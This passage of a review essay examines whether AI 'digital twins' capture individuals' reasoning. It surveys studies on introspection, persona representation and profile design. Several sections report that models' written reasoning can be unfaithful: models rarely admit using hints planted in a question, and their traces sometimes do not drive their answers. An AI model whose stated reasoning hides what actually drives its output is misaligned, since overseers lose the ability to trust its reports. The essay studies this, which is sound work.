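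Gu and colleagues also had three senior doctoral students judge 100 proposals from each of four setups, which paired GPT-5.1 or Qwen-3-235B with papers on either earlier topics or the new topic. With papers on earlier topics, the judges found that GPT-5.1 transferred the researcher's pattern of thinking in 2 percent of its proposals, tried and failed to do so in 38 percent, and only imitated past research in 51 percent. They saw no relation to the researcher in the other 9 percent. With papers on the new topic, GPT-5.1's successes rose to 4 percent and its failed attempts to 67 percent. Qwen-3-235B succeeded in none of its proposals with papers on earlier topics and in 1 percent with papers on the new topic.

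These judgments are better evidence of failure than the automatic scores are of success, but they were hard to make. The judges' agreement was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also rated only the models' proposals, and they might not have recognized a consistent pattern of thinking in all of the researchers' real papers either if they had read them without knowing who wrote them. The models saw only two past papers at a time, which is little evidence for inferring anyone's style of thought.

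Attempts to improve the models are similarly hard to interpret. One method had Qwen-3-8B rewrite its proposals to fit a profile of the researcher, which raised its average score from 3.56 to 3.97. But the profile described the researcher under the same five headings that GPT-5-nano used for scoring, so the model in effect had the scoring criteria. Training a separate version of the model on each researcher's papers barely changed the scores.

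Researchers write introductions after most of the work is done, often with colleagues, and revise them to satisfy reviewers. An introduction presents the reasons that justify a project and may leave out the failed experiment or chance conversation that started it.

### The case for simulating thought

In *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), like Kim and Boggust, want more than accurate predictions from a simulation meant to guide policy. A city planning to install surveillance cameras, for example, needs to know whether stricter rules on the footage would change objectors' minds.

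They use "reasoning fidelity" to mean more than a match between two sets of reasons. A model has it if it can build and revise a chain of beliefs as a person does. Its reasoning must be traceable, so that an observer can follow the steps from belief to opinion. Its beliefs must also change sensibly when circumstances change, and it should reuse pieces of reasoning in new settings. For example, someone with views about housing density and public transport can combine them to judge a plan for apartments near a train station.

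To build such a model, Li, Wu and colleagues would interview people and turn their answers into a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, a resident says that people worry less about privacy when they know how the authorities use the footage. The diagram has an arrow from transparency to privacy concern, and another from privacy concern to opposition. With illustrative numbers, not measured ones, more transparency from the city lowers the probability that the resident worries about privacy from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposition from 0.7 to 0.2.

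The proposal includes three tests of a simulated person: whether its diagram resembles the real person's, whether its beliefs fit together, and whether they change sensibly when a fact changes. These tests emphasize how the reasons respond to change more than Kim and Boggust's representational adequacy does.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, put part of the idea into practice in *HugAgent*. They asked 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning (the rules on what can be built where). Participants rated their support for a policy and how much various reasons mattered to them. They then said how these ratings would change under new conditions, for example if cameras kept footage for only two days. A chatbot also interviewed each participant at length about the reasons for their views.

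The models had two tasks. The first was to determine whether a participant thought a factor, such as more reliable technology, would raise or lower support for a policy. The second was to predict the participant's ratings after a change, with credit for near misses. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Information or method | Effect of a factor | Ratings after a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
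| GPT-4o with the person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with another person's answers on the same topic | – | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Participants' own answers 14 days later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

GPT-4o clearly used what each person had said, because someone else's answers on the same topic helped it no more than demographic facts did. But on the second task it beat the most common answer by only about five points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the newer models in the study, reached 68.6 percent, ten points above the most common answer. The figures for the participants themselves come from only 13 people.

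The models' main weakness was failing to predict that a person's view would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49 percent of the time, but it predicted the direction of change with 89 percent accuracy. Longer interviews didn't help with this task, although they tended to help with the first one.

Li, Mo and colleagues conclude from the drop between topics that the models match related statements within a topic and don't learn how a person reasons. The drop could also occur because people reason differently about different subjects. Someone who judges cameras by their effect on privacy may judge new apartments by their effect on traffic. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how well, for example, a close friend could predict a person's views on zoning from a conversation about cameras.

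### Whether people know their own reasons

All of these studies use people's explanations as the standard, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which something influenced people's responses without their knowledge. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the higher-order mental processes behind their behavior. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

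In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some rounds, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People usually failed to notice the switch and readily explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to details that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

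Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behavior by judging what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would. This makes comparisons with language models especially difficult, because the models have learned from human writing what people consider plausible. If Ruth doesn't know why she declined the job, she and her twin may agree only because both give the conventional explanation.

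Li, Wu and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model that invents reasons after the fact is only doing what people do. They reply that even an imperfect human justification draws on the person's memories, values and beliefs about cause and effect, while a language model's may draw on none of these. Choice blindness counts against their claim about people, since a person can justify a choice they never made. Their claim about models is empirical, so researchers have to test whether a model's stated reasoning drives its output.

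But the experiments don't show that people are always wrong about themselves. People had no good reason to prefer one pair of identical stockings over another, and nothing important depended on which of two faces they found more attractive. Someone who spends three weeks deciding whether to move 200 miles has compared the options many times and probably discussed them with others. She may still not notice some influences, such as the manner of the person who made the offer.

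The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a narrower use of verbal reports. Explaining an action afterwards requires people to remember and interpret what they did, whereas thinking aloud during a task only requires them to voice what is already in their attention, such as "that one pays more, but I could lose everything." Think-aloud reports are incomplete, because habits and quick perceptions may never reach attention, but people are less likely to invent what they report.

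By this standard, the sunscreen explanations are relatively weak reports, because the women gave them after making their ratings. In the *HugAgent* interviews, people talked through their views at length, but the chatbot also pressed them to justify those views. Li, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simplify or rationalize, and that the answers don't give direct access to thought.

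More recent work measures the accuracy of self-knowledge by estimating from a person's choices how much weight they gave each feature of the options, then comparing these estimates with the weights the person reports. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, notes that correlations between weights measured in different ways typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the average correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of the participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

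Given these results, if Ruth says that distance mattered more to her than salary, she is probably right, though less certainly than if she were reporting her age. Her account is less reliable on influences she had no reason to think about.

### What people's explanations are still good for

Imperfect reports can still help researchers choose between accounts of a person's decisions, if the researchers test those accounts against behavior. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. They had Llama 3.1 70B write formulas that might describe how each person chose. In one condition they gave the model only the person's choices, and in the other they also gave it what the person had said. They scored the formulas on ten choices withheld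 from the model.

The transcripts led to a better-fitting formula for 59.7 percent of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4 percent of participants, they led to a different type of formula. For example, someone's best formula might change from one that compares the two gambles directly to one that first calculates an overall value for each gamble and then compares those values. Because each formula had to predict choices, a participant's false statement about their own method could suggest a bad formula but would not improve its fit.

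The change in type is harder to interpret than the improvement in fit. Xie and colleagues ran the search ten times per person in each condition and kept the best formula. They don't report how often the type would change if they repeated the search without transcripts. With so few choices per person, some of the 69.4 percent could be due to chance.

Asking people for their reasons soon after they act, rather than in a later survey, should also make the answers more reliable, because people have less time to forget or reinterpret their reasons. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to record people's ordinary Amazon shopping for four weeks. After certain kinds of action, the extension had an 8 percent chance of asking the shopper why they had just done it. This produced 604 explanations from 51 shoppers, each linked to the page the shopper was looking at. However,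 frequent questions might change how people shop.

Asking a model for its reasons can change its answers too. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, found that between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices changed when they were asked to give reasons first. Researchers who score both a twin's answers and its reasons should therefore also record its answers without asking for reasons, because accuracy measured with reasons may not apply to a twin that will be used without them.

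Like a correct answer, a match between a twin's reasons and a person's needs a baseline. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that good predictions and plausible reasons are not enough for an explanation, because a system could predict a choice by one method and then invent reasons for it. He suggests comparing a model's reasons with those of a "narrator" that is told only the choice and has to justify it. If a model told only that a 44-year-old pharmacist with two children turned down a distant job gives Ruth's reasons as often as her twin does, the twin's match is no evidence that it has captured anything particular to her.

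## Tests of what drives the model's output

Ruth's twin may give the same reason for refusing that Ruth did, that her mother needs help, even if something else led to the refusal. The model could have produced the refusal because of Ruth's age and children, then taken a fitting explanation from the interview.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) warns researchers not to rely on a model's explanations as they might on a participant's. Researchers have spent years developing ways to detect errors in people's explanations, but models' explanations may be wrong in other ways. A model's reasoning trace is therefore evidence of mechanistic fidelity only if there is separate evidence that it helped produce the answer.

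### Checking the trace against the action

The simplest test is whether the model does what its reasoning implies. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) applied this test to language models playing Texas Hold'em poker, where two numbers can summarize much of a player's reasoning. *Equity* is the player's chance of winning the pot. *Pot odds* are the amount the player must pay to stay in the hand, as a share of the pot after that payment. Wang told the models to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet.

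The models wrote their two estimates, the rule and their decision on labeled lines, then gave their action separately. This let Wang check whether the decision followed from the reasoning and whether the action matched the decision.

| Model | Action differed from stated decision | Decision broke the model's own stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 3.1% |
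| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | Not tested |

The models almost always did what they had just said they would do, though the DeepSeek figures cover only the 62 percent of its responses that included the labeled lines. When Wang instead used a simple program to find the decision in ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch between decision and action rose to 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Gemini. The program often picked out an action that the model had mentioned but rejected. Researchers who extract a twin's conclusions from prose could make the same mistake and wrongly judge the twin unfaithful.

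The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and correctly restated the rule, which required a raise. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength." Of its 218 departures from the rule, 99.5 percent were on the cautious side. In a separate run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such departures from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, so an inability to apply the rule does not explain all of them.

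Ruth's twin might have a similar fault. It could correctly write that she would move for a 30 percent raise, note that the offer meets this condition, and still decline because moving is a big step. Wang suggests that a model's general caution could override a simulated person's character in this way, but did not test this.

Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence about what drove the action. The models generated the action right after the decision, so matching the two only required repetition. A decision can also follow logically from the stated reasons even if it was fixed before the model generated them.

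### Editing the trace

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons affect its output by changing those reasons. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move.

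The researchers took the beginning of the reasoning from one situation and inserted it into another, where the model had originally made a different move. They then made the model choose immediately. On average, it assigned a 60 to 67 percent probability to the move that went with the inserted reasoning and 13 to 17 percent to its original move.

Adding a single sentence could have a similar effect. When the researchers added a claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 percent, and switched in 62.5 percent of cases if that probability was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases.

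The written reasoning therefore influenced the model's choices, but not all of it was needed. Okcu and colleagues forced a choice at many points in each trace and found that the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the model announced its choice in the text, and in all but one its preference had settled before the announcement. The second half of such a trace may read like a comparison of options even though the model's preference no longer changes. If a twin first mentions the health of Ruth's mother near the end of a long trace, her health may have had little effect on the answer.

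The influence of a trace also depends on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested this on problems that a model had solved correctly, by putting an error into one step of the trace, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on knowledge questions and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning tasks. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was less likely to follow the errors on all of the tasks.

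*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other research with similar results, where reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to do the task. A model can often answer a survey question as Ruth would without writing out any reasoning first, so a trace for such a question is less likely to be faithful than a trace for a difficult calculation.

Kim and Boggust's proposal to edit the reasons in a simulation has not yet produced comparable results for twins. In Ruth's case, a researcher could replace "my mother needs help" with "my mother is well" in the trace and have the twin continue from there. If the twin then accepted the job, the sentence must have mattered. A second refusal would be harder to interpret, because the original reason might not have affected the decision, or the new sentence might have had no effect because it contradicted the interview. Changing the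 mother's health in the profile as well would remove the contradiction.

### Causes that the trace leaves out

A model's answer can also depend on something its trace never mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early demonstration from 2023, in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36 percent, but the models' explanations never mentioned the order. By 2025, researchers were testing models trained to reason at length, and these models acknowledged less than 20 percent of the time that they had used hints planted in a question.

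Planted hints are artificial, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of odd behavior in ordinary conversations. An AI agent changed one part of a prompt at a time, and the researchers compared about 30 responses to each version. In one example, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

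The main experiments used models that answered without written reasoning. When the researchers applied the method to reasoning models, they found that the causes of many behaviors were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning trace, and that some traces were unfaithful.

The same method would make a test that changes the mother's health in Ruth's profile more reliable. A researcher could present the job offer to the twin 30 times with each version of the profile, because a single changed answer might be due to chance. The test would also work on models whose internal activity is secret.

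Such tests are needed even when the model predicts correctly. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reported no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. However, the final step from reasoning to answer tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of the answer (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets). If twins follow this pattern, their traces will be least reliable on close decisions, where a recruiter would most want to know what could change Ruth's mind.

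### Reading and altering internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small program that tries to read a particular fact from the activations. They can also alter the activations, for example by adding a fixed pattern of numbers (*steering*), and see whether the model's behavior changes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers have to alter the activations to show that the model uses it.

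From the activations during reasoning, Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well how strongly the model favored one move over the others. But when they added a pattern associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than when they added a random pattern. Replacing all the activations for the last dozen or so words with those from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases. They caution that other interventions might work better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports a similar result for Gemma 2, whose activations could be used to predict whether it would follow an error, but changing them gave little control over whether it did.

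Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading a model's activations helps predict its behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter that model's behavior. Opus predicted no better with three tools for interpreting activations than it did from the conversation alone. The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never showed that one had caused the other. On this evidence, a researcher would learn more about Ruth's twin by editing its profile than by reading its activations.

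### Comparing Centaur with brain scans

Binz and colleagues also compared the activations of Centaur, their language model fine-tuned on human choices, with brain scans of 94 people. Each person made 300 choices in a treasure-hunting game or an abstract version of it. Centaur was not trained on either version.

The researchers recorded Centaur's activations before each choice and after each result. For every person and brain region, they fitted a formula on two blocks of scans to predict brain activity from those activations, then tested it on a third block. Predictions based on Centaur were consistently better than those based on Llama, the model they had built Centaur from. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, the highest correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was about 0.37.

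In a second comparison, five people read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. Centaur's advantage over Llama averaged only 0.007 in the correlation and was barely statistically significant.

These results suggest that training on choices made Centaur's activations more informative about brain activity, at least in the game. They don't show that Centaur and the players chose in the same way. When a player finds treasure, their brain responds and the text Centaur reads changes. A formula can therefore predict the brain's response from Centaur's activations even if the brain and the model process the event differently. The scores also don't show whether Centaur captured anything specific to each player. To test that, researchers would need to check whether its activations for one player predict that player's scans better than they predict another player's.

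The LAPITHS researchers argue that systems nobody claims work like a mind can achieve similar results. They gave general-purpose language models information about the game and asked them to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision. The average correlation between the answers and human scans was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

Their general point is sound, but this experiment adds little to it. The prompt included an example brain-activity pattern, which the researchers acknowledge the models may have partly reproduced. They also calculated a different correlation from Binz and colleagues, comparing the 14 regions with one another at each decision. Because some regions are usually more active than others, a model could score well by repeating one typical pattern 300 times. Binz and colleagues predicted how activity in each region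 varied over time, so a constant pattern would have scored nothing. The LAPITHS researchers themselves say the two sets of figures are not comparable.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also tested how well general-purpose models predicted the players' choices. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 (lower is better), close to Centaur's 0.51. But they could see the current round's payoffs, which a player could not know before choosing. Without this information, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.67 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.69, about the same as guessing. The paper therefore does not show that general-purpose models can match Centaur on equal terms.

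A separate part of the critique compares Centaur's design with theories of how people learn in this game. According to these theories, people adjust their expectations after each result, work out where their first choice is likely to lead, and keep information in a memory that holds only a few items. The researchers credit Centaur with keeping information, but not with the memory limit or the other two abilities. They based this judgment on the model's general design and did not test its activations. A network without a built-in planning component might still have learned to plan. Binz and colleagues say they hope to study Centaur's internal processing in future work.

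### How models represent the characters they play

Research on personas has begun to show what changes inside a model when it takes on a role. *The Assistant Axis* compared the activations of three models as they played many characters. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant, which was near one extreme of that dimension.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied this relationship in more detail in *Many Are My Names* (2026), using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. In three separate conditions, the model answered as itself, answered as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), or wrote stories. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as a formal tone or the subject of teaching.

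When the model played a character, it kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added others for the character's style and interests. Characters in its stories lacked that core. When the researchers strengthened individual features, some made the model stop playing the character and comment on how it would play the role. Others kept the model in character but made it repeatedly ask whether it could help.

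A twin is also a role, so it may keep some of the assistant's tendencies. That could help explain why the GPT-4.1 twins that Peng and colleagues tested answered more like the model without a persona than like the people they were modeled on. This explanation is untested. Danilov and colleagues used only a few words to assign each invented character, and a profile with hundreds of a real person's answers might change the model's activations much more.

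*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering on public figures such as Marie Curie as well as on personality traits. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Imitating a particular person requires specific knowledge, which adding one pattern to the activations apparently doesn't supply. A researcher is therefore unlikely to find a single pattern that represents Ruth.

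Even traits can be difficult to isolate. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which patterns for personality traits worked better for detecting a trait than for changing it, and another in which the patterns for different traits were not independent. Trying to make Ruth's twin more cautious might therefore also make it less sociable.

We found no study that tests the internal mechanism of a real person's twin. Even Deng and colleagues, who designed their twins to be interpretable, explain only how a person's survey answers affect the predictions.

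Such a test could start with two versions of Ruth's profile that differ only in her mother's health. If the twin declined with one version and accepted with the other, a researcher could copy activations between the two runs to find which ones changed the answer. This would require a model with public weights, but many of the best-known twins run on closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The researcher would also need evidence that Ruth's own decision depended on her mother's health, which no test of the model can provide.

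## Whether modeling a person's reasoning improves prediction

A researcher can give Ruth's twin either her entire interview and survey or a shorter account of how she decides, for example that she puts family before pay and compares options for weeks. If the shorter account leads to better predictions than the full record, it is useful even to someone who cares only about predictions. Several groups tested versions of this idea in 2026.

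### More reasoning or better reasons

The simplest approach, having the model reason for longer before it answers as the person, does little by itself. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a 2026 Pew Research Center study in which simulated survey answers matched people's about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports little or no consistent gain from switching on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3 models that predicted users' behavior from long histories. The models often wrote generic justifications or shallow guesses. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) suggests that similar results arose because answering a survey question doesn't require a chain of steps as a math problem does, and because the models failed to work out which facts about a person mattered most.

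People's own accounts of their thinking can help models predict what they will say next. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with AI assistants and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then predicted people's next messages. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average score was 21.6 with the conversation alone and 30.6 when the notes were added. Both scores are poor, since 25 means minimal overlap with the real message. The researchers used only notes that an AI judge had rated as informative, and some may nearly give away the next message. In one sample reaction, the person wanted suggestions for specific hotels within budget.

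The same three models were bad at inferring the notes. Their guesses averaged 2.93 out of 5 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, where 3 means the guess captured some of the thought but not its core. Pandey and Jajoo found a similar contrast with sunscreens, where women's own reasons improved predictions but generated reasons made them worse.

### Reconstructing what a student was thinking

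*INSIDE the Student's Mind* (Niousha, Kang and Norouzi, 2026) used models to predict the code students would submit next in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students could resubmit their homework until it passed every test, and an AI tutor gave many of them written feedback after a failed attempt. The models received up to ten of a student's earlier attempts at the problem, with the feedback.

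Nobody had recorded what the students were thinking, so the researchers used GPT-5 to reconstruct it. They gave GPT-5 the code that each student submitted next and had it infer what the student probably understood, felt and intended, then write this as a short inner dialogue in the student's voice. The researchers fine-tuned small models, with seven or eight billion weights, to generate a dialogue and then the code. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on code alone. They trained on students from spring 2025 and tested on students from spring 2024.

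The main measure was the share of tests that each submission passed. The table shows how far, on average, the simulated pass rates would have to move to match the distribution of the students' pass rates. The ranges cover three Qwen models.

| Method | Problems seen in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted to write code | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned on code alone | 0.14–0.15 | 0.01–0.03 |
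| Fine-tuned on dialogue and code (INSIDE) | 0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |

GPT-5 did badly because it wrote better code than the students did. Adding the dialogue to fine-tuning improved results on familiar problems but slightly worsened them on new ones. On other measures for the new problems, the dialogue brought the code's length closer to the students' but made violations of Python's style guide less realistic.

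Niousha and colleagues suggest that this pattern depends on how often students failed. On the familiar problems, 55 percent of students' submissions failed every test, compared with 43 percent of those from a model fine-tuned on code alone. The dialogue reduced this gap. Students did better on the new problems, so there was less of a gap to correct. If this is right, the dialogue may have helped mainly by making the models less competent overall. The measure can't show whether the dialogue captured anything about a particular student, because the score would stay the same if the simulated submissions were matched to the wrong students.

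INSIDE's "reasoning alignment" of up to 57.9 percent comes from a separate test. GPT-5-mini split each generated dialogue into claims, such as an intention to add a base case (the condition that stops a function from calling itself), and checked whether the student's actual edit reflected each one. INSIDE reached 57.9 percent on new problems, where the same underlying model scored 56.0 percent when the researchers only prompted it to produce a dialogue. Both figures have a standard error of about two points, so the difference could easily be chance. On familiar problems, the best INSIDE model scored 51.8 percent and the best prompted model 49.6 percent.

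This test compares the dialogue only with what the student did, so it can't show whether the dialogue matches what the student thought. One student may add a base case because she understands recursion and another because the tutor told him to, but their edits look the same. GPT-5's own reconstructions scored 95.2 percent, which is expected because GPT-5 could see the edits when it wrote them. Niousha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may have made the students' thinking seem more coherent than it was, and they propose checking the dialogues against what students say when they think aloud.

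They also mention reinforcement learning as an alternative to training on reconstructed reasoning. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had already tried it with Qwen3-8B in *HumanLM*. Their model generated statements about a user's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance or communication style, and an AI judge rewarded statements that fit what the user wrote. The comparison model also reasoned before responding, but the judge rewarded only its final response.

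Wu and colleagues tested both models on six kinds of writing, including news comments, book reviews and emails, using material dated after the training data. HumanLM scored an average of 13.2 percent for matching the content of users' responses, and the comparison model scored 10.4 percent. In a live test, 111 new people replied to a Reddit post and rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. HumanLM's reply got the highest rating 41.4 percent of the time, and the comparison model's did 27.9 percent of the time. The gain extended to new material and new people. But the judge inferred users' states from their replies, and nobody asked the users what they had believed or felt.

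### How a person decides and what the person values

A study from the University of Chicago separated two things that an account of someone's reasoning usually combines. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, took 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and had GPT-4.1 mini turn each person's survey answers into three profiles:

- *Background* covers who the person is and what they know and believe.
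- *Decision procedure* covers how they approach choices, such as whether they enjoy thinking hard, whether they hold out for the best option, and what kinds of mistakes they make on reasoning tests.
- *Evaluation* covers what they value, including their budget, their attitude to risk and how much they would pay for things.

Ruth's habit of comparing options for weeks would belong under decision procedure, and her putting family before pay under evaluation.

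GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini then predicted each person's answers to 120 items. Of these, 80 were about cognitive biases and 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price. The table shows how each change to the prompt affected accuracy, in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Change | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| All three profiles instead of the raw survey transcript | +1.27* | +1.19* |
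| All three profiles instead of a free-form description of the same length | +1.05* | +0.57 |
| Adding evaluation to the other two profiles | +1.44* | +1.22* |
| Adding decision procedure to the other two profiles | +0.59 | −0.17 |

Once the model had the profile of what people value, adding the profile of how they decide didn't detectably improve its predictions. Letting GPT-4.1 mini draw bolder inferences about each person didn't help either.

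The evaluation profile's benefit came from the purchase questions, where it raised accuracy by 3.40 points with nano and 2.60 with mini. This is unsurprising, because the profile drew on other answers about what people would pay. On questions about sunk costs, where money already spent can sway a decision it shouldn't affect, the profile lowered accuracy by 7.35 points with nano and 11.40 with mini. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the survey's 17 tasks equal weight, adding the evaluation profile no longer improved overall accuracy, and the three profiles together beat the raw transcript only with mini.

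The researchers didn't train the models on these tasks, but they took the profiles and the test questions from the same survey, so the study doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to another. They judged the profiles only by the predictions and don't claim that the profiles describe psychological causes. The gains are also much smaller than the six-point gain that Park and colleagues got by fine-tuning a model on other people's interviews and answers, without an explicit account of how anyone decides.

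### Learning which answers matter for one decision

Deng and colleagues, in the same Chicago group, had tested a more selective approach in August 2026. Their procedure is meant to pick out the few survey answers that bear on purchase decisions.

The search for traits began with 20 people's decisions about 20 products. A language model read the purchase questions and proposed six traits that might affect the decisions. For each trait, the system found the relevant survey answers and checked whether adding them to the prompt made GPT-5.4 nano more accurate. Two traits passed, spending restraint (measured with four survey questions) and a preference for distinctive brands (measured with three). The system then compared ways of combining them and chose a simple rule in which restraint makes a purchase less likely, especially if the product isn't a necessity, and a preference for distinctive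 brands makes someone less likely to buy a clearly mainstream product.

The researchers then tested the same traits and rule, unchanged, on 30 other people and 20 other products. These people had answered every purchase question twice, in separate rounds of the survey, so each prediction has two scores, one for each answer.

| Model and information | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round |
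|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano with the full transcript | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with the full transcript | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano with seven answers and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| People's agreement with their own other answer | 85.0% | 85.0% |

GPT-5.4 nano was significantly more accurate with seven well-chosen answers than with the full transcript, and at least as accurate as the larger GPT-5.4. The gain held for new people and new products, but not when Deng and colleagues applied the approach to a different kind of task, questions about cognitive biases. There, none of nine proposed traits produced a detectable improvement over a model with no information about the person.

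The researchers also trained small decision trees on the original 20 people's purchase decisions. A tree that used facts about the product and each person's scores on the two traits was right 68.5 percent of the time in the second round. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the people, it was right 65.2 percent of the time, so only about three points depended on having the right person's scores. A tree that used the seven answers separately did equally well with the wrong person's answers. Combining the answers into traits therefore seems to have helped the tree distinguish people, but most of its accuracy came from predicting which products people in general would buy. The researchers do not report shuffling scores for the language model, so it is unclear how much of its gain of five to seven points was specific to individuals.

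### Personality and habits across situations

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that people have stable tendencies that particular situations activate. Someone might be trusting with friends, for example, but guarded when money is at stake. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Chicago one, built this theory into a method called SPIN, described in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*.

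SPIN calls a language model in three stages. First, the model receives only a participant's profile and turns it into scores for five traits, such as sensitivity to fairness, along with rules for how the person behaves, such as cooperating less when there is a risk of betrayal. It then uses these scores and rules to estimate the participant's state in a particular situation, including trust, inner conflict and fear of exploitation. Finally, it generates a decision using only that state and the task.

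The researchers simulated two sets of classic experiments. Shafir and Tversky's 1992 studies include a prisoner's dilemma in which participants sometimes know what the other player chose. Prentice and Miller's 1993 studies examine how students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking on campus. The table shows how closely the simulations matched the original results, where 1 is a perfect match. The alternatives included demographic profiles and life stories, with and without free-form reasoning.

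| Model | SPIN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.846 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.869 | 0.770 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 0.821 | 0.750 |

Removing the stage that estimates the participant's state lowered the match by 0.036 to 0.055, and removing the personality stage lowered it by 0.021 to 0.033.

However, these scores compare group results, such as the share of participants who cooperated. The simulated participants did not model specific original participants, so the study can't show whether SPIN would predict any individual better. The experiments are also decades old and probably familiar to the models, so the results are weak evidence of how SPIN would perform on unfamiliar tasks. The inferred states can't be checked against what the original participants felt, because there was no record of it. The states did change in sensible ways, with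 trust lowest when the other player had chosen to compete, but anyone who read the scenario would expect that. Deng, Li and colleagues caution that SPIN is not a validated psychological measure.

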